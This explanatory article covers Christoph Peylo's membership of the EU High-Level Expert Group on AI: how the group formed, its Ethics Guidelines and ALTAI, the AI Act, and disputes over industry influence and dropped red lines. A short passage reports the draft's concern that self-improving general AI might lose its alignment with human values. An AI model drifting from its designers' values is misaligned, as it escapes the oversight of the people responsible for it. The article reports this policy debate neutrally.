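# Christoph Peylo and the EU High-Level Expert Group on Artificial Intelligence

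## The expert group and Peylo's seat on it

Christoph Peylo is a computer scientist and manager who set up the Bosch Center for Artificial Intelligence (BCAI), the AI research and development unit of the German engineering company Robert Bosch GmbH. From 2018 to 2020 he sat on the High-Level Expert Group on Artificial Intelligence, a temporary body of about fifty people that advised the European Commission, the executive of the European Union. The group's main work was the Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI (the Guidelines), a voluntary code published in April 2019. The Commission says that the idea of trustworthiness in the Guidelines, and the seven requirements that go with it, guided its later steps towards AI legislation.

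Peylo studied computer science, computational linguistics and AI, and took his doctorate in AI. According to *Christoph Peylo*, a speaker biography from the International Association of Privacy Professionals, he held jobs from software engineer to managing director of a software company before he joined Deutsche Telekom in 2006. He worked at Deutsche Telekom Laboratories in Berlin and at T-Systems, the group's IT services arm. He also ran a Telekom start-up that developed a secure mobile phone on a bare-metal hypervisor, software that runs directly on the hardware and keeps systems separate. He moved to Bosch in 2017 to establish BCAI. Bosch's *Christoph Peylo*, a press photograph caption, gives his title as global head of the centre, with sites in Palo Alto, Bangalore and Renningen.

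The IAPP biography for a 2024 conference talk lists Peylo as Chief Cyber Security Officer of Robert Bosch GmbH and leader of the Digital Trust project, which aims to ensure that the company's AI products are trustworthy. It also lists him as a member of the board of managers of the Charter of Trust, a cybersecurity alliance of companies, and of an AI advisory board at Bitkom, the German digital industry association.

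### Why the Commission wanted a group, and how it chose one

In October 2017 the European Council, where the heads of the member states' governments meet, invited the Commission to propose a European approach to AI. The Commission responded in April 2018 with a strategy that had three aims: more investment, preparation for social and economic change, and a suitable ethical and legal framework. The expert group was to help with all three, but there was a further reason for its work on ethics. Nathalie Smuha, a lawyer who coordinated the group at the Commission, describes in *The EU Approach to Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (2019) how competing principles from governments and private initiatives had accumulated, leaving organisations in the EU's single market unsure which ones to follow.

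The Commission already had a statement of principles from a standing panel of academic ethicists, but it lacked a text that would help a developer work out how to secure "human autonomy" in a product. According to Smuha, this is why the group had to include engineers, lawyers, companies and consumer groups as well as philosophers.

The European Commission's *Call for Applications for the Selection of Members* went out on 9 March 2018, some weeks before the strategy itself, with a deadline of 9 April. It gave the future group three jobs:

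- to recommend policy on the medium- and long-term challenges of AI;
- to propose ethics guidelines, on subjects from safety and privacy to the future of work;
- to steer the European AI Alliance, an online forum open to anyone with an interest in AI.

According to a footnote, nothing the group delivered would bind the Commission to any follow-up. Members would serve for two years without pay, apart from travel and subsistence costs.

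The European Commission's department for digital policy, DG Connect, assessed the applications. It looked for good English and competence in AI or a related field such as law, ethics, business or labour economics. It also wanted organisations to put forward a representative of suitable rank. Members of parliaments could not apply. The Commission had planned for at most 30 members in its call for applications. It received nearly 500 applications and named 52 people on 14 June 2018, as it announced in *Commission appoints expert group on AI and launches the European AI Alliance* (2018). It drew replacements for members who left from a reserve list, and the final membership was 50.

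The group's size drew questions for years afterwards. Thierry Breton, then the commissioner for the internal market, defended it to the European Parliament, saying that the two main documents covered so many subjects and that the group had needed companies of different sizes and sectors (Breton, 2022, *Answer given by Mr Breton on behalf of the European Commission*).

### The types of seat

The call offered three types of membership. A Type A member sits in a personal capacity and must act independently and in the public interest. A Type B member represents an interest that several organisations share, and may not speak for any single one of them. Under Type C the member is an organisation, which can be a company, a university or a trade union, and it sends a representative. (Public bodies could join as Type E members without going through the call.)

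Only Type A applicants had to file a declaration of interests and be free of circumstances that could give rise to a conflict. After appointment, the European Commission's *Rules of Procedure of the High-Level Expert Group on Artificial Intelligence* required the chair to remind Type A members of this obligation every year. Members also had to report any relevant change at once. Types B and C instead needed an entry in the EU's Transparency Register, the public list of organisations and people who try to influence EU policy. The call did not ask company representatives for a declaration, presumably because everyone knows whose interests they represent.

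Peylo's role in the group depended on the type of seat he held. In a Type A seat, he would have had to commit to the Commission that he would act independently of his employer, and back this up with a declaration, whereas in a Type C seat, Bosch would have been the member and Peylo its delegate.

It is still unclear which of these it was. The Commission committed to publishing the members' names by category in its register of expert groups. But EU Monitor's *High-Level Expert Group on Artificial Intelligence* (2018), a copy of the register entry from September 2019, has no list of members, and the announcement of June 2018 does not sort the 52 members by category.

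Two phrases suggest different answers about whether the seat was Bosch's or Peylo's own, but neither is strong evidence. In its February 2020 press release, *AI code of ethics*, Bosch wrote that it had "signed up to" the expert group, which would suit a company seat. The IAPP biography calls Peylo an "appointed member", which sounds personal. However, DG Connect appointed the members of all three types, including organisations, so "appointed" fits any of them. And people could sign up only to the AI Alliance, not to the expert group.

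A declaration of interests in Peylo's name would be good evidence of a Type A seat. In March 2026, the researcher Manon Sebah asked the Commission for all members' declarations, which she reported were missing from the public register, in a request titled *AI HLEG Declarations of Interest and internal administrative files*. The Commission missed its deadline of 25 March and an extended deadline of 20 April, then sent three replies with attachments. The website hosting the request still lists its outcome as unknown.

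### From the first meeting to the last document

The expert group met for the first time in Brussels on 27 June 2018. The European Commission's *Minutes of the 1st Meeting* (2018) list 44 of the 52 members as present. Officials told them that Europe lagged behind the United States and Asia in AI investment, and that the ethical framework must not become too theoretical. They also announced the Finnish business executive Pekka Ala-Pietilä as chair. The members then split into four groups to rank themes for the ethics guidelines, and reshuffled the groups to rank themes for policy and investment. Members were already raising points they would later argue over. One wanted the ethical framework to develop in parallel with a legal one that could protect consumers, while another comment put European competitiveness first.

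The expert group split its work between two working groups. Nozha Boujemaa chaired the one on the Guidelines and Barry O'Sullivan the one on the Policy and Investment Recommendations for Trustworthy AI (the Recommendations), according to slides for a talk at the European Parliament by Thomas Metzinger, a philosopher and member of the expert group (Metzinger, 2019). The rules required the whole expert group to adopt each final text, by consensus as far as possible. Failing that, a simple majority could decide, and members who voted against or abstained could attach their reasons.

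The Commission also invited people from the reserve list to the workshop that followed on 20 September. The working title at that point was "Trusted AI". The European Commission's *Outcomes of the AI HLEG Workshop of 20 September 2018* (2018) records that some experts preferred "trustworthy", because trust would have to come from what AI applications demonstrably did. The published title used their word.

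By the time the members met in Helsinki on 8 and 9 October, the work was divided among twelve sub-groups, four for the Guidelines and eight for the Recommendations. Each had two rapporteurs, members who gathered contributions and kept the current draft on a shared Commission platform. The slides for that meeting, the European Commission's *AI HLEG Meeting* (2018), set three rounds of writing, with deadlines on 21 October, 16 November and 3 December. Members could also use a "help-line" for fact-finding, whose helpers included the consultancies McKinsey and Accenture. The sub-groups on the public sector and on citizens had attracted little interest. A month later the organisers were still short of text, and they told every member to join the core writing team of two sub-groups, according to the slides for 8 November, also titled *AI HLEG Meeting* (European Commission, 2018).

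The first draft of the Guidelines appeared on 18 December 2018. The call had scheduled it for that summer, which was unrealistic because the group first met in the last week of June. A public consultation then ran until 1 February 2019 and drew more than 500 sets of comments, and representatives of the member states gave theirs on 22 January. The expert group met twice in February and a last time on 18 and 19 March, then delivered its revised text to the Commission. The European Commission's *Explanatory Memorandum to COM(2019)168* (2019) dates the handover to March. The Guidelines were published on 8 April.

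Smuha counts nine meetings in person over those nine months, and concedes that the timetable drew heavy criticism, some of it from members. The members had meant to try out the Guidelines' assessment list on real cases before releasing it, but the timetable left no time for this. In January 2019, Sabine Köszegi, a member and professor of labour science at TU Wien, described the discussions as "intense, difficult and at times emotional". The group argued until the final hour of the final meeting about the risk from artificial general intelligence, meaning a machine that could learn any intellectual task a human can.

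The expert group published the Recommendations on 26 June 2019, and the Commission then extended the group's mandate by a year. During that year, the group piloted the Guidelines with outside organisations and produced two more documents. The first was the revised assessment list, ALTAI, published on 17 July 2020. The second applied the Recommendations to the public sector, healthcare and manufacturing. DIGITALEUROPE's *High-Level Expert Group points to lack of skills, data and infrastructure* (2020) dates it to 23 July. DIGITALEUROPE, a trade association for the digital industry that had taken part in the group's work, called it the final deliverable. The mandate ended that month.

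### Peylo in the papers

The attendance list shows that Peylo attended the meeting of 27 June 2018, but what he contributed there is unknown. The minutes name officials and the chair but do not attribute the members' remarks, and the report on the September workshop likewise credits views to "some experts". The rules made deliberations confidential unless a majority of the members, with DG Connect's agreement, chose to open them.

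The Helsinki slides and the European Commission's *Agenda AI HLEG Meeting* (2018) for 8 November both list the sub-groups' rapporteurs by first name, and no Christoph is among them, so Peylo did not lead any of the twelve sub-groups in the autumn of 2018, when the members wrote the first draft. Like every other member, he was supposed to join two writing teams, but the slides do not record who joined which. None of these papers assigns him to a working group or connects him with a particular passage or proposal. They also do not record whether he came to later meetings. His continued membership does not prove that he did, because DG Connect could replace anyone who missed two in a row but did not have to.

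Peylo signed the Guidelines, as did every other member, and Smuha reports that none used the right to write a dissenting opinion. Signing was a fairly loose form of assent, since the document's first page says that members do not necessarily agree with every statement in it. His views also can't be safely inferred from his employer, because Smuha writes that members often did not divide by stakeholder group on the most disputed points.

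During the expert group's second year, Peylo was also on the steering group for a German roadmap on AI standardization, run by DIN, Germany's national standards organisation. DIN's *Steering group for the Standardization Roadmap on Artificial Intelligence (AI)* lists him, under Robert Bosch GmbH, among the twenty former members of the group that guided the roadmap's first version between August 2019 and November 2020. The group, which also included people from ministries, research institutes and companies such as Siemens, IBM and Microsoft, set the roadmap's structure, content and strategic direction. DIN does not specify what each member was responsible for.

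## What the group's documents ask for and how they work

The expert group wrote the Guidelines for "AI practitioners", its term for the people and organisations that develop AI systems, supply data for them or put them to use. The term excludes consumers. Smuha describes the three chapters as moving from the abstract to the concrete, from four ethical principles to seven requirements to a list of questions about a particular system. The questions were new, and the group included them because it worried that signing up to another voluntary set of principles could become a publicity exercise with no action behind it.

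### From three components to seven requirements

The Guidelines define trustworthy AI by three components. It is lawful, meaning it complies with all applicable laws; ethical, meaning it respects ethical principles and values; and robust, both technically and in its social setting, because even a well-meant system can cause unintended harm.

The group assumed legal compliance and wrote its guidance on ethics and robustness, so working through the Guidelines does not establish that a system is legal.

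The four principles draw on the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights and on international human rights law:

- Respect for human autonomy: people who deal with an AI system must remain able to decide for themselves, and the system must not deceive or manipulate them.
- Prevention of harm: this includes mental as well as physical harm. The group asked for particular care where one side has more power or information, as an employer has over employees.
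- Fairness: benefits and costs should fall justly and without unfair bias, and people should have a way to contest a decision.
- Explicability: an organisation should be open about what a system is for and what it can do, and should be able to explain its decisions, as far as possible, to the people they affect.

A developer can't build "fairness" directly, so the second chapter turns the principles into seven requirements. The European Commission's *Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI* (2019), a web page that accompanies the document, summarises each one:

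- Human agency and oversight: people should be able to make informed decisions, and someone should oversee the system.
- Technical robustness and safety: the system should be secure, accurate and reliable, with a fallback plan for when something goes wrong.
- Privacy and data governance: beyond protecting personal data, the organisation should look after the quality of its data and control who has access to it.
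- Transparency: people should know that they are dealing with an AI system and what its limits are, and the organisation should be able to trace and explain its decisions.
- Diversity, non-discrimination and fairness: the system should avoid unfair bias and be accessible to people with disabilities, and the people it affects should have a part in its development.
- Societal and environmental well-being: the organisation should consider effects on society, on other living beings and on future generations.
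- Accountability: someone should answer for the system and its results, auditors should be able to examine it, and people it harms should have redress.

### Three forms of human oversight

Under the first requirement, the group distinguished three arrangements for oversight, and its definitions are narrower than the everyday use of the terms.

Human-in-the-loop means "the capability for human intervention in every decision cycle of the system". The group added that in many cases this is neither possible nor desirable.

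The group defines human-on-the-loop as "the capability for human intervention during the design cycle of the system" and "monitoring the system's operation". In writing about autonomous weapons, the phrase usually describes a supervisor who can intervene while the machine is running. The group places intervention in the design phase and does not specify how much the person monitoring the system can do.

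Human-in-command means "the capability to oversee the overall activity of the AI system", including its economic, social, legal and ethical effects, and "the ability to decide when and how to use the system" in a given situation. That can mean deciding not to use the system, or making sure a person can override it.

The group left open the choice among the three, but said that, other things being equal, a system needs more testing and stricter governance the less oversight people can exercise over it.

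### When two principles conflict

The group acknowledged that its principles can conflict, with no fixed solution. Its example was predictive policing, which may prevent harm by reducing crime but may also require surveillance that intrudes on liberty and privacy. A similar conflict can arise within a single system, where a more accurate model may be harder to explain.

The Guidelines set out a procedure for handling conflicts between the principles rather than ranking them. The developer first identifies the interests and values at stake, then states the trade-off openly and assesses the risk that each option poses to ethical principles and fundamental rights. Whoever decides must give reasons, document them, answer for the choice and keep reviewing it. If no ethically acceptable trade-off exists, the system should not go ahead in that form. The Guidelines exclude some rights, such as human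 dignity, from this balancing.

The procedure leaves a lot to the organisation's own judgement. Two companies could follow it conscientiously and reach opposite conclusions about the same product, and the Guidelines give an outsider little basis for calling either wrong. The procedure does produce a written record of who decided and why, but this helps only if somebody later asks to see it.

### How the 2019 list became ALTAI

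The assessment list in the third chapter of the Guidelines had its first proper test in the pilot, which ran from 26 June to 1 December 2019 and was open to anyone. More than 350 stakeholders took part, according to the European Commission's *Assessment List for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence (ALTAI)* (2020).

Feedback came in three ways. Everyone who registered received a survey. A smaller number of European organisations, chosen to represent different sectors, gave in-depth interviews. Anyone could also post comments and examples of good practice on the European AI Alliance forum.

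Participants saw room to improve the list's content, its structure, how feasible it was to complete, and how it related to existing rules and practices. The High-Level Expert Group on AI describes its response in *The Assessment List for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence*, the introduction to the online version. It shortened the list, removed overlapping questions, made the wording consistent and used fewer ambiguous adjectives. It added jumps that let users skip questions that don't apply, based on their earlier answers. It also separated legal obligations from recommendations, which is probably the most useful change for a company, since the two carry very different consequences.

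Nearly all of these changes make the list easier to fill in. Feedback from people who had volunteered to try the list could not establish whether filling it in leads to better systems.

### Who answers, and who checks

ALTAI, the revised list, exists as a document and as a prototype web tool with one section for each of the seven requirements. The High-Level Expert Group on AI's *How to complete ALTAI* recommends that a mixed team answer the questions: designers and developers of the system, data scientists, procurement and legal staff, management, and the front-end staff who will work with it. A team that gets stuck can look for help on the AI Alliance or seek outside counsel. Organisations may also select the questions relevant to their system and add their own.

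The web tool colour-codes its questions by function. Answers to questions on a white background describe the system, and answers to blue questions contribute to the recommendations. For questions in red text, the organisation rates its own compliance with the relevant requirement. The tool then generates a list of recommendations and a chart of how far the system meets each of the seven requirements, according to the organisation's own assessment.

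Nobody checks the answers an organisation gives in ALTAI or requires it to act on a bad score. Only the organisation sees the results, and the chart is solely there to help it find areas for improvement. The group's members state in a disclaimer that they do not guarantee that a system assessed with ALTAI meets the requirements, and that they accept no liability for losses from relying on the results. A customer or regulator can therefore learn very little from a good score.

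### A camera on a production line

Suppose a manufacturer installs a camera above a conveyor belt. A model examines each metal part and triggers an arm that pushes the faulty ones into a bin. The camera has a wide field of view, so it also films the workers at the line, and the company keeps the footage for a month. This example and the answers below are invented, but the questions come from ALTAI.

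One question under privacy and data governance is whether the organisation trained or developed the system using personal data. Because the model learned from pictures of metal parts, a hurried team could truthfully answer no and overlook the camera footage. Another question in the section is whether the organisation considered the system's impact on the rights to privacy and data protection. To answer that, the team has to work out why the company keeps the footage, who can watch it and whether the camera needs to capture faces.

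Another question, under societal and environmental well-being, is whether the organisation informed and consulted the affected workers and their representatives in advance. This question poses the most serious problem, because if the company put up the camera over a weekend and told nobody, the answer is no, and the team can't fix that by adjusting the software. An engineer working alone might never think to ask it, which is a good argument for the mixed team.

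By contrast, the question of whether the system risks creating human attachment or encouraging addictive behaviour barely applies. It is relevant to a chatbot or a video feed, but the team answers no because people won't grow attached to a system that inspects parts.

Sorting parts mainly raises the questions on accuracy, and their importance depends on the part. If the camera wrongly passes a scratched cover, the company has an unhappy customer, but passing a cracked brake component is far more serious. In that case, the team would want to know whether the training images reflect the lighting and materials on the actual line.

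The three forms of oversight also look different here. With a human in the loop, an inspector would have to confirm every rejection, and the conveyor moves too fast for that. A human on the loop could be the engineer who sets the rejection threshold during design and then watches the reject rate. The plant manager, as the human in command, decides whether to run the system on this line and whether it should record people.

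The footage also involves a trade-off between transparency and privacy. An engineer may want it because it shows how a fault arose, and traceability is part of the transparency requirement, but the workers have an interest in not being filmed all day. Under the group's procedure, the company would write down both interests, look for a less intrusive option, such as cropping the picture to the belt, and then record who made the choice. If the company keeps the full footage anyway, its chart, which only the company will see, may show a weak score for privacy.

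### The Recommendations and the sectoral paper

The group wrote the Guidelines for practitioners and the Recommendations for the EU institutions and the member states. The 33 recommendations fall under eight themes. Four cover the areas that AI should benefit: people and society, companies, the public sector, and research. The other four cover what Europe needs to achieve those benefits: data and infrastructure, skills, governance and regulation, and investment.

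Only some of these proposals matter much to a manufacturer. The group wanted public-private partnerships for particular industries and public support for companies adopting AI. It also called for lawful and ethical ways of sharing data. Sharing would help manufacturers because one factory may see too few examples of a rare fault to train a model. The group also proposed retraining the existing workforce and taking a human-centric approach to AI at work, which would include workers filmed by a factory's cameras.

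The group recommended that governments match the strictness of rules to the risk, review current laws, including those on liability, and consider new laws where existing ones leave gaps. It also wanted a single European market for trustworthy AI. A company that sells the same inspection system in several countries would find one set of rules simpler than a different set in each.

The group's final paper covers the public sector, healthcare and manufacturing, which it treats together with the Internet of Things (machines and devices that exchange data over a network). The European Commission says the paper explores how the Recommendations might be put into practice. It is a policy paper, so a factory that wants a procedure to follow would still use ALTAI. The shortages of skills, data and infrastructure that DIGITALEUROPE picked out from the paper were already themes of the Recommendations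 a year earlier.

### What the AI Act made binding

The AI Act, a law the EU adopted in 2024, sorts AI by risk. It prohibits a few practices and places its heaviest duties on systems it classes as high-risk. A system can enter that class in two ways. Annex III lists sensitive uses, such as AI in employment, education and credit assessment. Annex I lists EU product safety laws. An AI system is high-risk if it is a product covered by one of those laws, or a safety component of such a product, and the law requires a third-party conformity assessment.

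The Act refers to the Guidelines in a recital, part of its explanatory preamble, and describes the seven requirements there as non-binding principles. But much of their content reappears in the Act's duties for high-risk systems.

| Requirement in the Guidelines | Closest duty for high-risk systems in the AI Act |
|---|---|
| Human agency and oversight | Design the system so that people can understand, override and stop it |
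| Technical robustness and safety | Manage risks throughout the system's life; achieve suitable accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity |
| Privacy and data governance | Control the quality and relevance of training and test data; privacy itself remains mainly a matter for data protection law |
| Transparency | Keep logs and technical documentation; give users of the system clear instructions |
| Diversity, non-discrimination and fairness | Examine data for bias and correct it; meet accessibility rules |
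| Societal and environmental well-being | No general counterpart; the Act encourages voluntary codes of conduct |
| Accountability | Run a quality management system; monitor the product after sale and report serious incidents |

The sixth requirement lost the most in the change from ethics to law, perhaps because it is hard to test a single product for its effect on society. The Act keeps part of it in a narrower form, requiring employers to inform workers and their representatives before using a high-risk system in the workplace. ALTAI's question also covered consulting them, which the Act does not require.

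For most of the uses in Annex III, the provider (the company that develops the system or sells it under its own name) still assesses its own conformity. The main exception is biometric systems. Unlike with ALTAI, the provider must keep evidence, authorities can demand to see it, and a breach can lead to a fine.

As of December 2026, none of these high-risk duties applies yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026 for systems under Annex III and a year later for those under Annex I. Days before the first date, the EU postponed them through the Digital Omnibus on AI, a package of amendments formally titled *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026). The EU said it did this because technical standards were late and member states had been slow to set up the authorities responsible for the rules. The duties will now start on 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems and 2 August 2028 for Annex I systems.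 Companies that provide or use AI already have a lighter duty to take measures to support their staff's understanding of it, though the Omnibus does not require them to guarantee any particular level of understanding.

The Omnibus also affects the camera on the production line, because it narrows the term "safety component" to parts that are intended to prevent or reduce risks to health and safety, or whose failure would endanger people or property. According to a recital, a system that only handles quality control unrelated to safety does not perform a safety function. A camera that rejects scratched covers should therefore stay outside the high-risk class. Its classification would be less clear if the company relied on it to catch cracked brake components.

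A camera that stops a press when a hand comes too close performs a safety function, but under the Omnibus most of the Act no longer applies directly to machinery. The Commission must instead add matching requirements to the EU's Machinery Regulation, and these must apply by 2 August 2028.

The footage of the workers falls under different rules. The National Law Review lists employment among the uses for which duties now start in December 2027, and Annex III includes AI that monitors and evaluates workers' performance and behaviour. Storing video alone would not meet that description, although data protection law applies to it. If the company later added software that scored each worker's speed from the footage, the system would be high-risk.

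Even then, if the supplier lawfully puts one unit of that model on the market before 2 December 2027, it can keep selling identical units after that date without meeting the high-risk requirements. The exemption ends when the supplier makes a significant change to the design.

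## The industry members and the dispute over red lines

When the Guidelines came out in April 2019, some of the people who had signed them were already criticising them in public. They said that companies held too many of the group's seats and had used them to remove the red lines, a list of AI uses that Europe would ban outright.

The fullest account is Klöver and Fanta's *No red lines*, which draws on interviews with members of the expert group, mainly Thomas Metzinger, who represented the European University Association, and Ursula Pachl of BEUC, the European consumer organisation. The research and advocacy group AlgorithmWatch published it as the English version of *Keine roten Linien*, an article on the German news site netzpolitik.org.

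### Three counts of the same group

Klöver and Fanta counted 23 people from companies such as Nokia, Google, Airbus and IBM among the 52 members. With the trade associations, industry had 26 seats, or half. By their count, just four members were ethicists, and ten organisations represented consumers or civil rights.

In the Commission's January 2022 answer to Parliament, Breton put the final membership at 50, with 23 from industry, 17 from academia, six from civil society and four from public bodies. Three months later, EUobserver's *How Big Tech dominates EU's AI ethics group* (2022) counted 26 business representatives out of 56, along with 21 academics, six civil society organisations and three public agencies.

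The totals differ because the membership changed. The group started with 52 members and ended with 50, and 56 is probably the number of people who ever held a seat. The industry figure also depends on whether trade associations count as industry. Klöver and Fanta give both figures, but Breton does not say how he classified the associations.

Industry's share is 44% or 50% in the first count, depending on how the associations are counted, and 46% in both the Commission's and EUobserver's. None of these is a majority, so the digital rights organisation Access Now, a member of the group, overstated industry's share when it wrote of "a majority of business representatives" in *Laying down the law on AI*. Pachl's phrase "industry-dominated" is easier to defend, because industry was the largest bloc in every count and, on the Commission's figures, outnumbered civil society by almost four to one.

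Pachl also objected to the group's membership. She said the software company SAP was in effect represented three times: by its AI expert Markus Noga, by the trade association DIGITALEUROPE, and by the group's chair, Pekka Ala-Pietilä, who sat on SAP's supervisory board. The group had no academic expert on data protection. EUobserver reports that the European Trade Union Confederation got in only after one of its member unions gave up a seat. It also reports that internal documents show the Commission had first planned for more civil society experts and fewer companies.

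DIGITALEUROPE's director-general, Cecilia Bonefeld-Dahl, saw the same membership as a strength. In DIGITALEUROPE's *AI Ethics guidelines* (2019), she credited the result to "a very diverse multi-stakeholder group". The Commission defended the membership by pointing to the many subjects the group's documents covered. That explains why companies were included, but it explains less well why they outnumbered civil society organisations by nearly four to one.

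### Funding ties among the academics

Counting seats by employer can understate the group's ties to industry. EUobserver found that at least nine of the academic and civil society members belonged to institutions, such as TU Munich, TU Delft and the French research institute INRIA, that had funding ties to large technology companies.

Two members had closer ties to technology companies. The philosopher Luciano Floridi headed the Digital Ethics Lab at Oxford, which Google and Microsoft funded. He also declared direct funding from Google and Facebook for a paper on AI principles that he published while in the group. Andrea Renda, a policy researcher, held a Google-funded chair at the College of Europe throughout his membership. Both denied any conflict of interest. Floridi said funders had no influence on his work, and Renda said Google had no part in his selection and never interfered.

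Mohamed Abdalla of the University of Toronto, who has compared the lobbying of technology companies with that of tobacco companies, told EUobserver that critics of the technology industry are less likely to apply for the posts it pays for. He was concerned that the views of those who do apply become over-represented, even if the money changes no one's mind.

Still, an institution's funding does not reliably predict how a particular member will act. TU Wien is on EUobserver's list, but Sabine Köszegi, its professor in the group, was among those who objected when Google's representative, Jakob Uszkoreit, proposed pasting part of Google's ethics guidelines into the text. Access Now also takes money from technology companies, but it was one of the most vocal advocates of red lines.

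Breton said the Commission scrutinised the declarations of interests that members serving in a personal capacity had to file. Outsiders could not check this because the Commission refused EUobserver access to the declarations, saying they contained personal data.

### How the red lines disappeared

Metzinger told Klöver and Fanta that he and Urs Bergmann, who developed algorithms for the online fashion retailer Zalando, had the job of defining the red lines. They held several workshops and came up with a list that included:

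- research on autonomous weapons;
- citizen scoring of the kind associated with China;
- automated identification of people by face recognition;
- AI systems that conceal what they are.

An early version of the Guidelines called these ideas by their original name, "red lines". *EU presents draft AI ethical guidelines*, a note by the law firm Freshfields, describes a leaked draft with a section called "Red Lines for the application of AI", which listed uses that "should not happen on EU-territory".

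Metzinger told EUobserver that industry members then issued an ultimatum over the term: "this word will not be in the document, or we are leaving". He said that after several meetings Ala-Pietilä, a former Nokia executive, told him to remove every reference to "non-negotiable" uses. Pachl separately named Bonefeld-Dahl as someone who made sure that "red lines" was removed. Bonefeld-Dahl declined to comment to Klöver and Fanta, and did not respond to EUobserver three years later.

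Two members from different organisations therefore agree that industry pushed for the deletion, but only Metzinger reports the ultimatum. Both wanted to keep the red lines, and nobody on the other side has publicly described the argument.

No published account names Peylo or Bosch among those who pressed for the deletion. The accounts mostly refer to unnamed "industry representatives", so they do not show whether Peylo was one of them. Members from companies did not all take the same side, since Bergmann helped write the list.

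The section had already been renamed "Critical concerns raised by AI" when the group published its *Draft Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI* on 18 December 2018, so the public consultation that followed can't have caused the change. The draft opened the section by acknowledging that members had not agreed on how far the listed uses were a concern, and asked the public for views.

The draft still covered all four subjects, but in milder terms. It warned that large-scale scoring of citizens' "moral personality" by public authorities endangered freedom and autonomy. For scoring in a limited area of life, it called for a transparent procedure and ideally a way to opt out. It supported the European Parliament's call for a legally binding position on autonomous weapons, but also noted that such weapons might reduce collateral damage.

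The final text, published in April, made the concerns even less prominent. It moved them from the first chapter, where they had come right after the ethical principles in the draft, to a closing section after the assessment list, alongside examples of what AI could do for society. The group also cut the principles from five to four, dropping "do good", and the requirements from ten to seven.

Metzinger said of the result, "There are no more non-negotiable ethical principles in this document." That goes too far, since the Guidelines exempt human dignity from any balancing. Smuha traces the new section on trade-offs to commenters who had asked what to do when principles conflict, a more ordinary origin than a deal with industry. But Metzinger has a point about applications. Under the Guidelines, a company planning a scoring system still has to decide for itself whether the system violates human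 dignity, a question that a red line would have settled.

### The fight over long-term risks

The most controversial part of the December draft was a short passage on three "potential longer-term concerns": AI that has subjective experiences, AI that makes and acts on its own moral judgements, and general AI that improves itself without supervision. The draft called these scenarios speculative and probably very unlikely, but argued that the possible harm was large enough to justify research. A footnote explained that the third kind of system might lose its alignment with human values as it rewrote itself, even if its designers had built those values in carefully.

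Here the threats to leave reportedly came from academics. Klöver and Fanta write that Floridi and Virginia Dignum, a researcher in AI ethics, said they would withdraw if the concerns stayed in. The final Guidelines mention the matter only in a footnote, which records that some members saw such systems as examples of long-term risks while "many others consider this unrealistic". Olle Häggström, a Swedish mathematician who worked with Metzinger on text for the Guidelines late in the process, wrote on his blog that none of that text made the final version. He shared Metzinger's disappointment with the outcome.

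Smuha writes that members generally accepted the need to assess long-term risks but disagreed about whether these particular scenarios counted. This dispute, like the one over the dropped principle of doing good, often cut across stakeholder groups.

In both disputes, a minority could block text that most of the other members would accept. Smuha argues that because the group adopted its text by consensus, no stakeholder group could impose its views on the rest. That is right about adding passages, but a few determined members could get one removed by threatening to leave. Industry did not need a majority to get rid of the red lines, and two academics may have been enough in the dispute over long-term risks.

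### The charge of ethics washing

Metzinger called the whole exercise ethics washing. By this he meant that companies take part in debates about ethics to delay or prevent binding law, so that they can carry on business as usual. His examples included a Facebook-funded ethics institute in Munich and the ethics codes that companies such as Google and SAP had written for themselves. He thought governments did it too, by setting up commissions instead of regulating.

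In *Ethics as an Escape from Regulation*, written before the Guidelines, Wagner (2018) criticised the way European bodies mixed ethics with fundamental rights. He noted that the principles drawn up by the Commission's standing ethics panel covered sustainability but left out freedom of assembly.

Some commenters on the December draft raised the same worry, and the expert group set up a small legal task force to address it. The draft had combined compliance with the law and respect for ethical principles in a single component of trustworthy AI. The task force separated them, making "lawful" its own component. The final text also repeats that the Guidelines are not meant to replace or deter regulation.

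Some evidence suggests that the ethics work delayed the discussion of law. According to Klöver and Fanta, the group suspended its talks on legislation in November 2018 because it feared missing the deadline for the Guidelines, and this suited DIGITALEUROPE, which saw little need for stricter rules. Pachl thought the important questions were legal from the start, such as who is liable when something goes wrong and several companies are involved.

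Smuha answers that the Commission had asked for voluntary guidelines, so critics who wanted binding rules were criticising the wrong body. She adds that the same group was preparing advice on regulation, and that existing EU law already applied to AI. The talks resumed, and the Commission proposed a law two years after the Guidelines. It is impossible to know whether it would have done so sooner without them. It is plausible that they delayed the proposal by some months, but if there was a plan to prevent regulation, it failed.

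Metzinger was also more generous to the text than his slogan implies. In *Ethics washing made in Europe*, an op-ed for the Berlin newspaper Der Tagesspiegel, he called the Guidelines "lukewarm, short-sighted and deliberately vague", but also described them as a compromise he was not proud of and "nevertheless the best in the world on the subject". He thought their basis in European fundamental values was excellent, but that they lacked substance on long-term risks and concrete applications. The Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Expert commentary* reproduces extracts from the op-ed.

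He sounded angrier by 2021. In *Geist aus der Flasche*, an interview with the German higher education magazine *Forschung & Lehre*, he blamed business representatives above all for stifling more serious ethical approaches, and said that companies openly threatened to leave Europe if it regulated. He granted them one good argument, that strict standards could drive research and researchers to countries with lower ones.

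### The Recommendations bring back a ban

In its Recommendations of June 2019, less than three months after the Guidelines, the expert group called for governments to ban the mass scoring of citizens, one of the uses on Metzinger and Bergmann's list, and to limit AI-based surveillance. Boing Boing's *EU expert panel calls for a ban on AI-based risk-scoring* reported this, drawing on an article by James Vincent in The Verge. Smuha adds that the group wanted the EU to explore binding rules for the "critical concerns" in the Guidelines. The group also asked the EU to consider compulsory traceability, auditing and advance oversight for systems that could significantly affect people's lives.

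This complicates the account of an industry veto. The group still had its large business bloc, and Bonefeld-Dahl and Pachl were jointly responsible for the chapter on regulation. Perhaps industry members found a ban easier to accept in advice to governments than in a code that companies were supposed to adopt. In addition, few of them sold products for state scoring of citizens.

DIGITALEUROPE said it disagreed with some of the recommendations but fully supported the overall approach, and singled out the call for regulation in proportion to risk. Pachl told EUobserver that the advice on regulation had ended up "rather watered-down". Fanny Hidvegi, Access Now's member of the group, found the document vague about safeguards, red lines and enforcement.

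In *A Critical Take on the Policy Recommendations* (2020), the legal scholar Michael Veale instead faulted the group for how it framed the problem and whose expertise it drew on. He also argued that it failed to acknowledge the power that comes with controlling the infrastructure of the digital economy, an objection that a longer list of banned uses would not have addressed.

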